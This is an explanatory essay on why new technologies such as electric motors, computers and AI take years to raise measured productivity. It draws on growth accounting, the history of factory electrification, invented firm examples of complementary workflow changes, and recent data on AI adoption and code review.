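# Productivity J-curves and the delayed economic payoff of new AI

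## Why a useful technology can be slow to show in the economy

The Solow paradox, or productivity paradox, is the observation that a new technology can spread through offices and factories for years without any improvement in official productivity figures, which compare what an economy produces with what goes into producing it. It is named after Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *We'd Better Watch Out* (1987), a July review of a book on American manufacturing for the *New York Times Book Review*, he wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

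Solow made the remark in passing while criticising the book's argument. Stephen Cohen and John Zysman believed that programmable machines had revolutionised manufacturing, but they declined to show that productivity growth had changed as a result, saying this would depend on how effectively firms used the machines. Solow called that a cop-out. He pointed out that productivity growth had slowed during the supposed revolution, in Japan as well as in the United States.

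DeLong's *Productivity Growth in the 2000s* reports that American output per hour worked grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 1.3% a year from 1973 to 1995. Output per hour doubles in about 25 years at the earlier rate and in about 54 years at the later one. If the earlier rate had continued until 1995, an hour of American work would have produced nearly 40% more that year than it did.

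Productivity growth returned to 2.8% a year from 1995 to the third quarter of 2002, and DeLong reports that nearly all observers credited computers and communications equipment. Solow changed his mind too, telling the *New York Times* in 2000, "You can now see computers in the productivity statistics." A reader quotes the interview in a comment on Yoram's blog post *Solow's computer age quote*.

The timing alone doesn't show that computers had been a good investment all along and simply paid off late. Growth may have slowed after 1973 for reasons unrelated to computers, and the recovery may owe more to the much better machines of the 1990s than to a delayed return on the old ones. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what the productivity figures include.

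### What the productivity figures measure

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, shows the limits of that measure with three imaginary trench-digging firms. Alice employs ten people, who dig a mile a day by hand. Bob digs the same mile with two people and an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight more employees, so Bob uses the same total inputs as Alice. Carlos also has two people and an excavator, but he digs a mile and a half.

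Carlos gets 50% more output than Bob from identical resources, perhaps because he schedules the work better or has trained his operators well. His advantage shows up in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain.

Nobody observes TFP directly. Statisticians find it by subtraction, through a method called growth accounting that Solow introduced in 1957 and that the bureau still uses, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook explains. They take the growth of output. From it they subtract the growth of capital, weighted by capital's share of income, and the growth of labour, weighted by labour's share. Suppose that capital earns 40% of income and grows by 3.5%, while labour earns the other 60% and grows by 1%. Together the inputs account for 1.4% plus 0.6%, or 2%. If output grew by 3%, the sum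 is:

3% (growth of output) − 2% (growth the inputs account for) = 1% (growth of TFP)

The weights depend on the assumptions that markets are competitive enough to pay each input what it adds to output, and that doubling every input would double output. Neither assumption holds exactly, and any resulting error ends up in the last number.

The calculation for a real economy is similar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that in American private business outside farming, output grew 2.6% in 2025 and combined inputs grew 1.7%, leaving TFP growth of 0.8% (the figures are rounded). Labour productivity grew faster, by 2.2%, because it also includes the gains from giving workers more equipment (0.9 points) and from a more skilled and experienced workforce (0.4 points). A technology can therefore raise labour productivity when firms buy more machines,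 as Bob did, or when they get more out of what they have, as Carlos did, but only the second raises TFP.

According to Baily (2023), Solow found in 1957 that about 80% of the historical growth in labour productivity came from this residual rather than from extra capital per worker. Economists often read the residual as technical progress, but it also includes any errors in the accounts. If firms in the example above had also built something valuable that statisticians didn't count, so that true output grew by 3.5%, true TFP growth would have been 1.5%, but the published figure would still be 1%.

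### General-purpose technologies and the assets around them

Most inventions cause no such trouble. A bottling plant that installs a faster capping machine fills more bottles the same week, and the accounts show it. The puzzle arises with what economists call a general-purpose technology, a term for which the usual definition comes from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg (1995). It has three marks:

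- Firms use it widely, across many sectors.
- It keeps improving.
- It prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it.

Steam power, electricity and computers are the standard cases. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue that AI, particularly machine learning, could meet all three tests.

One explanation for the delay is that firms have to change how they work to benefit from a general-purpose technology. If they could use it without changing anything else, it would raise output at once and in ways that are easy to measure. In practice, a firm has to work out new procedures, train its staff, give its managers time to gain experience and patch its software, which takes years. Factories needed about a generation to reorganise around electric power, and roughly two decades into the computer era, Robert Solow observed that computers were still not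 showing up in the productivity statistics.

Much of what firms build in those years is intangible capital, meaning lasting productive assets without physical form, such as procedures, training and software. The accounts record some of it, since the bureau counts research and development, software and artistic originals as capital. Business capital grew 2.7 percent in 2024, and 1.6 percentage points of that came from such intellectual property. But no invoice records the value of a reorganised claims department or a workforce that has learned to check a machine's output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe such assets as poorly measured in the national accounts, even when they are worth a lot to the firm.

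### Four things that move at different speeds

Talk about whether a technology "works" tends to run together four things:

- Capability is what the technology can do.
- Adoption is how many firms use it, and how much.
- True output is everything those firms produce, including lasting assets they make for themselves.
- Measured output is the part that the statistics record.

An invented firm shows how large the gap between a technology's usefulness and its economic effect can be. Marlow Claims settles claims for insurers, and its 100 staff close 2,000 a week. In the first year, a software company releases an AI tool that can assess nine in ten claims correctly, and the tool never improves after that.

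| Year | Claims the tool can assess | Staff using it | True output (in claims a week) | Measured output (claims closed a week) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 in 10 | none | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 9 in 10 | all | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 9 in 10 | all | 2,100 | 1,900 |
| 4 | 9 in 10 | all | 2,600 | 2,600 |

In year 1 the AI is available, but Marlow doesn't use it. In year 2 the firm buys a licence for everyone, so any survey would list it as an adopter. But a supervisor still has to sign every claim, and the supervisors can sign only 2,000 a week. Staff finish their drafts by lunchtime, and the files wait in a queue. Labour productivity doesn't change, and total factor productivity falls slightly because the licences are an extra input that hasn't increased output.

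In year 3 Marlow takes ten people off claims to sort old records, decide which claims can go through without a signature, and teach their colleagues the new rules. The remaining ninety close 1,900 claims a week, so measured labour productivity falls by 5%. But the ten used to close 200 claims a week. If the procedures they are building are worth at least that much, Marlow's true output has risen to at least 2,100 claims' worth a week. The statistics leave out the procedures because Marlow doesn't sell them.

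In year 4, the ten return to claims work under the new rules, and the firm closes 2,600 claims a week. Measured output rises by more than a third from the previous year, three years after the tool appeared, though the tool's capabilities have not changed. The payoff lag is the time between a capability becoming available and its effect on output.

Measured adoption of AI depends on what a survey asks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, plots the bureau's fortnightly business survey. In September 2025, when the survey asked about AI in producing goods or services, around 13% of firms with 250 or more employees reported using it. By October 2026 the figure was 40.7%, but the question had widened to cover any business function, so the two series are not comparable. Firms that use AI may also not use it deeply. A Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business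 owners found that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The owners had all been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are hardly typical, but the gap still suggests that use can run well ahead of integration.

Many firms report results roughly like Marlow's in year 2. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms were using AI. Nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, which may be part of the reason. Their answers are impressions rather than measurements,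 and an executive could easily overlook a small gain.

National figures can't quickly show whether a new technology is raising productivity either. American labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 but by 2.1% over the year to that quarter, as The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports. In the same release, statisticians raised their second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%. That revision of 0.7 percentage points is as large as many of the effects economists hope to detect.

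The rival explanations of Solow's paradox differ mainly over which step between a technology's capability and measured output is the problem. The technology may be less capable than its admirers believe, a view Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute to the economist Robert Gordon in the case of recent technology. It may also not be widely used. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, begins his review of the common explanations with the claim that computers were not "everywhere" in an economically important sense, since they made up a small share of output and of the capital stock. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put most weight on the slow work of reorganisation, which holds back true output, and on the failure to record that work as investment.

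Some economists attribute the slowdown in productivity growth to a different flaw in the statistics, which they say undercount improvements in quality and the value of free digital services. Chad Syverson examined this in 2017 and found that the undercounting was real but probably too small to explain the slowdown.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different forecasts. If the technology is overrated, the expected gains will not arrive later. If people already enjoy gains that the statistics leave out, a later surge need not follow. Weak figures today go together with strong ones later only if firms are still reorganising or are building assets that will pay off later. This is why Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, who saw AI as a return of the Solow paradox, found no contradiction between optimism about a technology and disappointing productivity data.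 Investors respond to expected gains while statisticians measure past output, so the two should disagree most while an economy is restructuring. However, an overrated technology would produce the same disappointing data in its early years.

For AI, the length of the delay matters for more than growth forecasts. Some researchers, including Paul Christiano, expect useful but limited AI systems to transform the economy before far more powerful ones arrive. If the delay is long, that might not happen, because the more powerful systems could arrive while firms are still reorganising around the earlier ones.

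## How electric motors took decades to raise factory productivity

The electric motor is economists' usual example of a long-delayed payoff. American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with one in 1883, but factory productivity did not take off until the 1920s. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford University, made the example famous by comparing it with the computer. In *Computer And Dynamo* (1989), he urged economists to consider a long enough period when discussing computers and productivity (a dynamo is an electric generator). In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he pointed out that motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half.

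Reliable motors of useful size went on sale in 1885. Most of the delay came afterwards, while manufacturers learned how to build factories around them.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) uses trade journals and the debates of engineering societies to reconstruct how factories distributed power. In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machinery by turning long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from there down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. Other belts ran through holes in the ceiling to the floors above.

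This arrangement wasted a lot of power. The whole network turned from morning until night, however few machines were working, and by estimates of the time a third to three-quarters of the engine's power went into turning the shafts. If a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. To keep machines close to the engine, owners tended to stack them on several floors of a compact building, which had to be strong enough to hold the machines and the shafting.

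The first electric motors replaced the steam engine. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the owners generated electricity at a dam upriver and installed motors in the basement, near the old steam engines. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill now got its power from a more convenient place, but the factory floor stayed the same.

In the 1890s some manufacturers began to break up the shafting. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors in perhaps 40 different shops, each turning a fairly short shaft. Engineers called this group drive. A foreman could stop one shop while the others ran, and a breakdown affected only the machines on that shaft. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%. But fuel for generating electricity made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a finished product. Even at 3%, saving a quarter of the fuel would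 cut total costs by only 0.75%.

The last step, called unit drive, was to give every machine its own motor. It usually cost more to install than group drive because it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. A shared motor could be fairly small because the machines on its shaft rarely all needed high power at once, whereas a machine's own motor had to meet that machine's peak demand. Unit drive saved more power than group drive, since a machine used electricity only while it was running, but the savings were again small relative to total costs.

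The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. Once the shafts were gone, managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them, so materials travelled less. They could run overhead cranes anywhere in the plant and let in more light. The roof no longer had to carry shafting, so builders could use lighter construction. They could also lay out a factory on a single storey. Operators could set the speed of each machine more precisely, and a growing firm could add a wing without stopping production to rehang the shafts. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area.

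An engineer at the Crocker-Wheeler Electric Company recalled in 1901 that factories had bought electric motors for the promised savings on coal, then found other savings that nobody had promised. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

A factory that used an electric motor to drive its old shafts had, like Marlow Claims in year 2, adopted the technology without changing what set the pace of work.

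### When the motors arrived and when productivity rose

Nobody collected figures on how many factories used each kind of drive, so Devine dated the change indirectly. He concluded that unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War. Engineers were still debating its merits in 1926, when a General Electric specialist thought individual motors "seem to predominate" only in newly installed equipment.

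The horsepower figures fit that date. Firms switching to unit drive would need much more motor capacity for the same machinery. In the table, power capacity per unit of capital hardly changes for twenty years and then rises by more than a third in the 1920s. The productivity figures, which Devine took from the economist John Kendrick, and the last column are indexes with 1879 set to 100.

| Year | Motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital | Power capacity per unit of capital |
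|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 | 75 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 | 76 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 | 71 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 | 96 |

Electric motors' share of factory power rose by 20 to 30 percentage points every decade, but output per hour grew by little more than 1% a year until 1919. It then grew by 72% in ten years. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, rose by about half over the same period.

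Manufacturing output grew by 64% between 1919 and 1929, while hours worked fell by 5% and capital rose by 8%. Because the inputs barely changed, nearly all the growth in output was growth in total factor productivity (TFP), however labour and capital are weighted. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) estimates that TFP in American manufacturing grew by 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 and 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929.

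To connect the surge with motors, David compared industries. He distinguished motors that only replaced a steam engine from "secondary" motors, which drove tools and machines on the factory floor. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that the move to secondary motors was strongly associated with the TFP surge of 1919 to 1929. David and Wright found that output per unit of capital also tended to rise more in industries that electrified more, and that this link grew stronger during the 1920s.

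These correlations are what we would expect if motors caused the surge, but they don't prove it. An expanding industry builds more new plants, and a new plant brings a new layout, newer machines and often new managers as well as motors. A comparison across industries can't easily separate the effect of the motors from the effects of these other changes.

### Why firms waited

David and Wright blame the slow adoption before the 1920s mainly on old factories that still worked. Suppose an old mill can make a roll of cloth for $9 in wages and materials. A new electric mill could make it for $7, but would also have to earn $3 a roll to repay its construction cost. The owner of the old mill has already paid for the building, so he compares $9 with $10 and keeps using it. A firm without a mill has to pay for a building either way, so it compares $10 for an electric mill with $12 for a new mill of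 the old type, and chooses electricity.

On this account, unit drive could spread only as fast as firms built new plants. Devine found that utilities had more success selling electric drive to firms that were putting up new buildings than to those that already generated their own power. Investment in new plant was high in the 1920s, so many more firms could start afresh.

Firms that kept their old buildings often added motors to the equipment they already had, which increased their capital without improving their layout. This may be one reason output per unit of capital was still falling in 1919, although the decline began when factories had few if any electric motors.

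Purchased electricity was also expensive at first. Its real price fell substantially only after about 1914 to 1917, as utilities built large central stations and joined them into regional networks. The utilities could raise money for these bigger systems once they had largely escaped regulation by individual towns. Manufacturers bought the power for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919. The shift to purchased power mattered most to small firms, many of which could not afford their own generators.

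Even a firm with money and cheap power needed someone who knew how to design an electric factory. David listed the shortage of such people among the causes of delay, and Devine describes how utilities tried to overcome it. In 1905, Detroit Edison began lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering and installation for free, because converting to unit drive did not automatically benefit a firm.

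The machines also had to change, because toolmakers had always built them for belts and pulleys. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their product line to unit drive, but one engineer complained that industry needed a complete redesign with motors in mind. A 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

David's final explanation for the delay is mismeasurement. He argues that firms tend to use a new technology first to offer better goods and services, and that statisticians miss much of the improvement. David and Wright mention electric light, which was safer than gas, and electric railways, which replaced horse-drawn trams. If statisticians missed the most in the early years, the lag would look longer than it was. But both examples come from outside manufacturing, so they can't explain much of the delay there.

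### Doubts about the electrification story

Some factories reported large gains very early. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. If firms could achieve this in 1901, it isn't obvious why the gains didn't appear in the productivity figures until the 1920s.

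The reports probably overstate the gains from electricity, since they came from manufacturers who were pleased enough to describe their experience at technical meetings. But even if they are accurate, they are consistent with a long lag. If plants making 5% of all manufactured goods each raised their output by 25%, total output would rise by only 1.25%, spread over the years the plants took to convert, and nobody would notice it in the national figures. A single factory could apparently benefit soon after it was redesigned, and the long delay arose because so few factories had been redesigned.

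A more serious problem is that other things changed in the 1920s. More than a million Europeans a year had emigrated to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this flow, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers began to choose workers more carefully and keep them longer. Henry Ford's assembly methods were also spreading, partly because Ford was happy to explain them to other manufacturers.

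David and Wright accept most of this. They call a purely technological explanation inadequate and attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and the change in the labour market. But they also give a reason to think that firms were doing more than replacing expensive workers with machines. Output per hour and output per unit of capital tended to rise together across industries. If firms had only been replacing workers, output per hour would have risen most where output per unit of capital did worst, because those industries would have bought the most machinery. David and Wright think that motors and high wages reinforced each other, for example because a breakdown cost more in a fast-moving electric plant, which made reliable workers worth more. If so, the surge can't be cleanly divided between the two causes.

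Part of the gain might also be an accounting effect. When factories began buying electricity instead of generating it, the boilers and generators moved from manufacturing to the utilities, so manufacturing appeared to need less capital. Devine acknowledges that this contributed to the rise in measured productivity, but it can't account for the whole surge. When David counted purchased energy as an input, TFP growth accelerated by 5.1 percentage points between the 1910s and the 1920s, compared with 4.7 points without that correction.

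In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas questioned whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. They studied patents held by publicly traded companies in the 1920s. A citation in a later patent suggests that the earlier invention helped prompt the later one, so patents for a general-purpose technology should be widely cited. After comparing electricity with other industries, they concluded that it did not qualify.

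*In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) replies that patents are the wrong evidence for effects on productivity. It uses Swedish data and cointegration, which tests whether two quantities that change over time keep a stable relationship. In broad branches of Swedish industry that used electricity for several purposes, electrification clearly raised energy productivity, or output per unit of energy. But energy was a small part of manufacturers' costs, so this result doesn't show that electricity raised TFP.

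A better answer to Moser and Nicholas may be that their patent-based test misses the changes that mattered most in factories, such as moving the lathes next to the drills, which a manager had no reason to patent. Rousseau and Jovanovic (2004) also compared electricity with information technology on the usual criteria. They found that electricity spread more widely through the economy, while information technology clearly improved faster and prompted more inventions. Electricity could therefore do poorly in a test based on patents and still take a long time to pay off.

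Evidence from other countries is harder to reconcile with this account. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century. It finds that the spread of electric power brought no general boost to productivity and that gains varied widely between countries.

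David and Wright had looked at two of these countries and found more encouraging results. In British manufacturing, TFP growth rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, and output per unit of capital rose in every industry group. In Japan, TFP growth rose from 2.2% a year in 1908–1920 to 4.3% in the 1920s, then fell back to 2.2%, though an older set of estimates shows slower growth in the 1920s than in the surrounding years. They explained Britain's smaller gain partly by its workforce. American high schools were producing young people who could read instructions and adapt to new routines, while Britain's old apprenticeships were in decline and little had replaced them.

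That explanation fits the idea that a technology pays off only with the right complementary investment, which can include schooling. It also makes the idea hard to disprove, because a defender can always blame a country's small gains from electrification on a missing complement. To test the idea, economists would have to specify the complements in advance and then check whether countries that had them gained more from electrification.

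The last objection to comparing computers with motors is that the price of computing fell much faster than the price of electricity. Jack Triplett argued that the timing of one therefore could not be a guide to the other, and on this point he seems to have been largely right. David replied with estimates by the economist Daniel Sichel. The real price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, not far from electricity's 7.0% a year between 1899 and 1948. But David thought it fairer to compare computers with electricity at a similarly early stage, and between 1892 and 1902 the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year.

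David also compared the spread of electric motors with that of computers. The power of secondary motors relative to all factory drive grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, and the contribution of computers relative to that of all business equipment grew by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. However, only the computer figure is adjusted for improvements in quality, and David had to extrapolate its last few years. He and Wright later warned that such statistical resemblances are more likely to be coincidences than signs of a common mechanism.

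### How abrupt the gain was

Productivity growth rose sharply in manufacturing, but the result differs for the whole economy. David and Wright estimate that manufacturing output per hour grew by 1.5% a year from 1899 to 1914 and by 5.1% a year from 1919 to 1929. At the earlier rate, output per hour would double in about 47 years, and at the later rate in 14. They fitted trends through the data to check that the acceleration was not just due to swings in demand during and after the war.

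These estimates don't include annual figures for TFP, so nobody can tell from them whether it rose steadily through the 1920s or mostly in a few good years. TFP growth in manufacturing then fell to slightly under 2% a year between 1929 and 1937. We might expect such a slowdown if firms had been making a single large improvement in how they worked, although the Great Depression makes those years difficult to interpret.

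Of 14 major manufacturing groups, 13 had faster TFP growth in the 1920s than in the previous decade. The exception was transportation equipment, which includes cars, and only because its growth had been exceptionally fast between 1909 and 1919. The economist Arnold Harberger compared productivity growth that raises all industries together to yeast, and growth that appears in unpredictable places to mushrooms. He found the mushroom pattern in the late twentieth century, but David and Wright found the yeast pattern in the 1920s. This suggests a common cause, but doesn't establish that it was electrification, because higher wages also affected every industry.

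Some industries had reached the turning point before the war ended. David and Wright report the amount of capital needed per unit of output for 17 industry groups. It rose in all 17 between 1899 and 1909, but in only 12 between 1909 and 1919. During the 1920s, it fell in 15.

Kendrick estimates that TFP in the private economy rose 22% over the decade, or about 2% a year, compared with 76% in manufacturing, 41% in mining and 14% in farming. His manufacturing estimate is a little higher than the figure above. Someone who followed only the national figures would have seen a good decade but little sign of how quickly factories were changing.

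David and Wright suggest that the First World War held back the spread of unit drive in the United States, leaving firms with more catching up to do in the 1920s. This may have made the American surge sharper than it would otherwise have been. Growth in Japanese factories rose and fell more gradually. Latecomers can also electrify faster, as Britain did. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones.

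The steady rise in the motors' share of factory power is also a little misleading, because it combines motors in the basements of textile mills with motors attached to individual machines. Only the machine-mounted motors allowed managers to rearrange the factory. The number of machines with their own motors probably rose more steeply in the 1920s, which would make the jump in productivity look less surprising.

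The case shows that a useful technology can take around forty years to produce a large gain in productivity, even in a rich country with capable engineers. But we can't infer from it how long the next delay will be, or that a surge will follow. David and Wright argue that this history was a good reason not to be disappointed in computers too early, but no basis for predicting that productivity must eventually accelerate. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, add a second case. They find that productivity growth tended to be lower in both the electrification era, which they date from 1894 to 1930, and the information technology era than at other times. Two cases are still very few. Economists also chose to study electricity because it eventually paid off, so we can't learn from its history how often a technology with disappointing early figures continues to disappoint.

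## Why a new tool yields little until work is redesigned

Two changes are complementary if making one increases the gain from making the other. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used this idea in 1990 to explain why manufacturers tended to adopt computer-controlled machines, short production runs and small inventories together rather than one by one. Electric motors and single-storey factories were also complements, since a motor was worth more in a building designed around it.

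The exact definition compares two gains. Write f(tool, workflow) for a firm's output, with 0 for the old version of each and 1 for the new. The tool and the workflow are complements if:

f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) > f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)

The left side is what the new tool adds in a firm that already has the new workflow, and the right side is what it adds in a firm that still has the old one. Swapping the roles of tool and workflow gives the same condition, so if the workflow makes the tool more valuable, the tool also makes the workflow more valuable.

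### Why testing one change at a time misleads

At Fernhill Loans, an invented lender, staff assess applications with a spreadsheet, and a manager checks every one. The new tool is an AI that assesses applications. Under the new workflow, staff decide ordinary applications themselves, and a manager checks only the difficult ones. The table gives Fernhill's weekly output, with the current arrangement set to 100.

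| | Old workflow | New workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 100 | 95 |
| New tool | 98 | 120 |

If Fernhill buys only the AI, output falls from 100 to 98, because finished assessments pile up on the managers' desks and staff spend time entering data into a second system. If it changes only the workflow, output falls to 95, because staff working without the AI make mistakes that someone has to correct. If it does both, output rises to 120. The AI therefore lowers output by 2 under the old workflow and raises it by 25 under the new one.

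A cautious manager would probably test each change separately. Both tests would show a loss, so Fernhill would stay at 100. If the manager added the two losses, she would expect 93 from making both changes, which is 27 too low. Her measurements would be correct, and a larger trial of the AI alone would only give a more precise estimate of the same 98. She would have to test both changes together to find the gain.

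Trying every combination is easy with two changes, but the number of combinations doubles with each further change. A firm considering ten changes can't try all 1,024 combinations. Someone has to work out which few are promising, which is one reason redesign takes time and skill.

The example also shows why there may be no single answer to how much AI adds. If Fernhill changes its workflow first and then buys the AI, the AI appears to add 25. If it buys the AI first, the AI appears to lose 2 and the workflow change appears to add 22.

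Two changes can be complements even if each one helps on its own. If the AI alone yielded 105, the workflow alone 103 and both together 120, the AI would add 17 under the new workflow but only 5 under the old one. Fernhill would then profit from each step and could reach 120 by trial and error, so a long delay would be less likely than if the first step lost money.

They are also more likely when redesign is expensive. Suppose redesign costs Fernhill the equivalent of 30 weeks of its current output. At a gain of 20 a week, the firm needs 150 weeks, or almost three years, to recover the cost. It might reasonably wait, even if it knows exactly how to redesign the work.

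In *Power and Prediction* (2022), the University of Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish two ways a firm can use AI. It can improve one task and leave everything else alone, which they call a point solution, or it can change several connected tasks to take advantage of AI, which they call a system solution. They expect the largest gains from system solutions, which take longer because more people have to change what they do.

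One of their examples is a restaurant that orders the same ingredients every week. An AI that predicts demand lets it order more in busy weeks and less in quiet ones, so it wastes less food. But its supplier now gets less predictable orders, and may run short or have to throw food away. For the full benefit, the supplier has to plan differently too, and the farms it buys from may have to as well. A test inside the restaurant would miss the supplier's problems.

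### Other reasons a payoff can be late

Slow diffusion can cause a payoff lag even when no complementary investment is needed. Suppose any lender could go from 100 to 120 simply by buying the AI, but only a tenth of lenders bought it each year. National output would rise slowly, although no firm would have to wait for its gain.

Individual learning delays the payoff differently. Fernhill's staff might get better at using the AI with practice, raising output from 98 to 104 under the old workflow. Regulation could also delay the payoff. Fernhill's managers might know how to reach 120 but still have to check every application because a regulator requires it. European data protection law, for example, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, with some exceptions.

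The cause of the delay matters because different causes have different remedies. A cheaper AI speeds up diffusion but doesn't remove a legal requirement. Staff can learn to use a tool in months, while a firm may need years to rebuild its procedures. The causes can also overlap. Few lenders will buy an AI that yields 98, so missing complements may themselves slow diffusion.

Data on how much firms use AI rarely separate these causes. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI employees and paid contractors, reports that the amount of text generated by ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT sold to organisations, grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. About half of that growth came from organisations that already had the product in June 2025. Those organisations may have been giving it to more employees, getting better at using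 it or redesigning their work.

American public companies that adopted the product also tended to be larger and to spend more on research, administration and sales. Chatterji and colleagues interpret this as a sign of earlier investment in intangible assets. If so, early adopters may already own some of the complements, and a simple comparison with other firms would overstate the AI's effect by including advantages that adopters already had.

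### What firms did with computers

Economists have tested the idea of complements most thoroughly on computers. Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt compared large American firms and found that, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, productivity was significantly higher at firms that combined investment in information technology with practices such as working in teams and letting employees make more decisions (reported by Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson, 2002, in *Intangible Assets*). Firms that used computers heavily also tended to employ more educated workers and to train them more.

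In 1998 Brynjolfsson and Hitt described a pattern similar to Fernhill's. Firms that combined computers with decentralised work were about 5% more productive than firms that did neither, while firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off. However, the firms chose their own computers and working practices, so the differences might have other causes. For example, a talented management team might choose both and also make the firm more productive in other ways.

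The timing of the gains provides separate evidence. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. When they compared changes over one year, computers contributed about as much to output as a normal investment would. Over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times greater. They suggest that firms were making large, slow investments in complements to computers, such as new forms of organisation.

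Poor data could produce some of the same pattern. If a firm's records of its computers contain random errors, the errors can be larger than the real change over one year, but they matter less over seven years, when the real change is bigger. The link between computers and output would then look weaker over short periods even if the benefit arrived at once.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2012), in *Beyond Computation*, conclude from case studies and firm-level data that the link between information technology and productivity emerged in firms well before the national surge in productivity. Similarly, some factories reported gains from electrification long before manufacturing as a whole did.

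Hitt and colleagues found that each dollar of a firm's computer capital was associated with about 12 dollars of stock market value. If investors valued computers at what they cost, the figure would be about one dollar. The researchers' explanation is that firms with many computers also own a lot of intangible capital, which investors pay for even though it doesn't appear on the balance sheet.

The authors interpret most of the extra value as a return on other spending that has to accompany the computers. If a $1,000 computer alone could make a firm $12,000 more valuable, firms would have kept buying computers until the opportunity disappeared.

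But the number has other possible explanations. Well-managed firms may buy more computers and also be worth more for unrelated reasons. Investors may have paid too much for computer-intensive companies, especially in the late 1990s. Either would make the hidden assets look more valuable than they are, and would also affect estimates of the productivity J-curve that use market values.

The figure also counts only hardware. When researchers later repeated the analysis, each dollar of hardware was again associated with more than ten dollars of market value. But when they included software and other spending on computer-related intangibles, each dollar of the total was associated with close to one dollar of market value. This fits the idea that firms had paid for the missing assets, and it helps explain the original figure, since some of those assets were software.

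### How faster coding ran into human review

Software development is a good place to look for the same problem with AI, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. A programmer saves a small set of changes as a commit, then gathers her changes into a pull request, a proposal that colleagues review before it becomes part of the product. A release is a version packaged for users.

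*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output of pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target after ten months. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase may have had nothing to do with AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Two methods that compared adopters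 only with developers who had not yet adopted gave smaller average gains, of about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

Reviewers struggled to keep up as the company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number. The number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The company responded mainly by using AI also to review code. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

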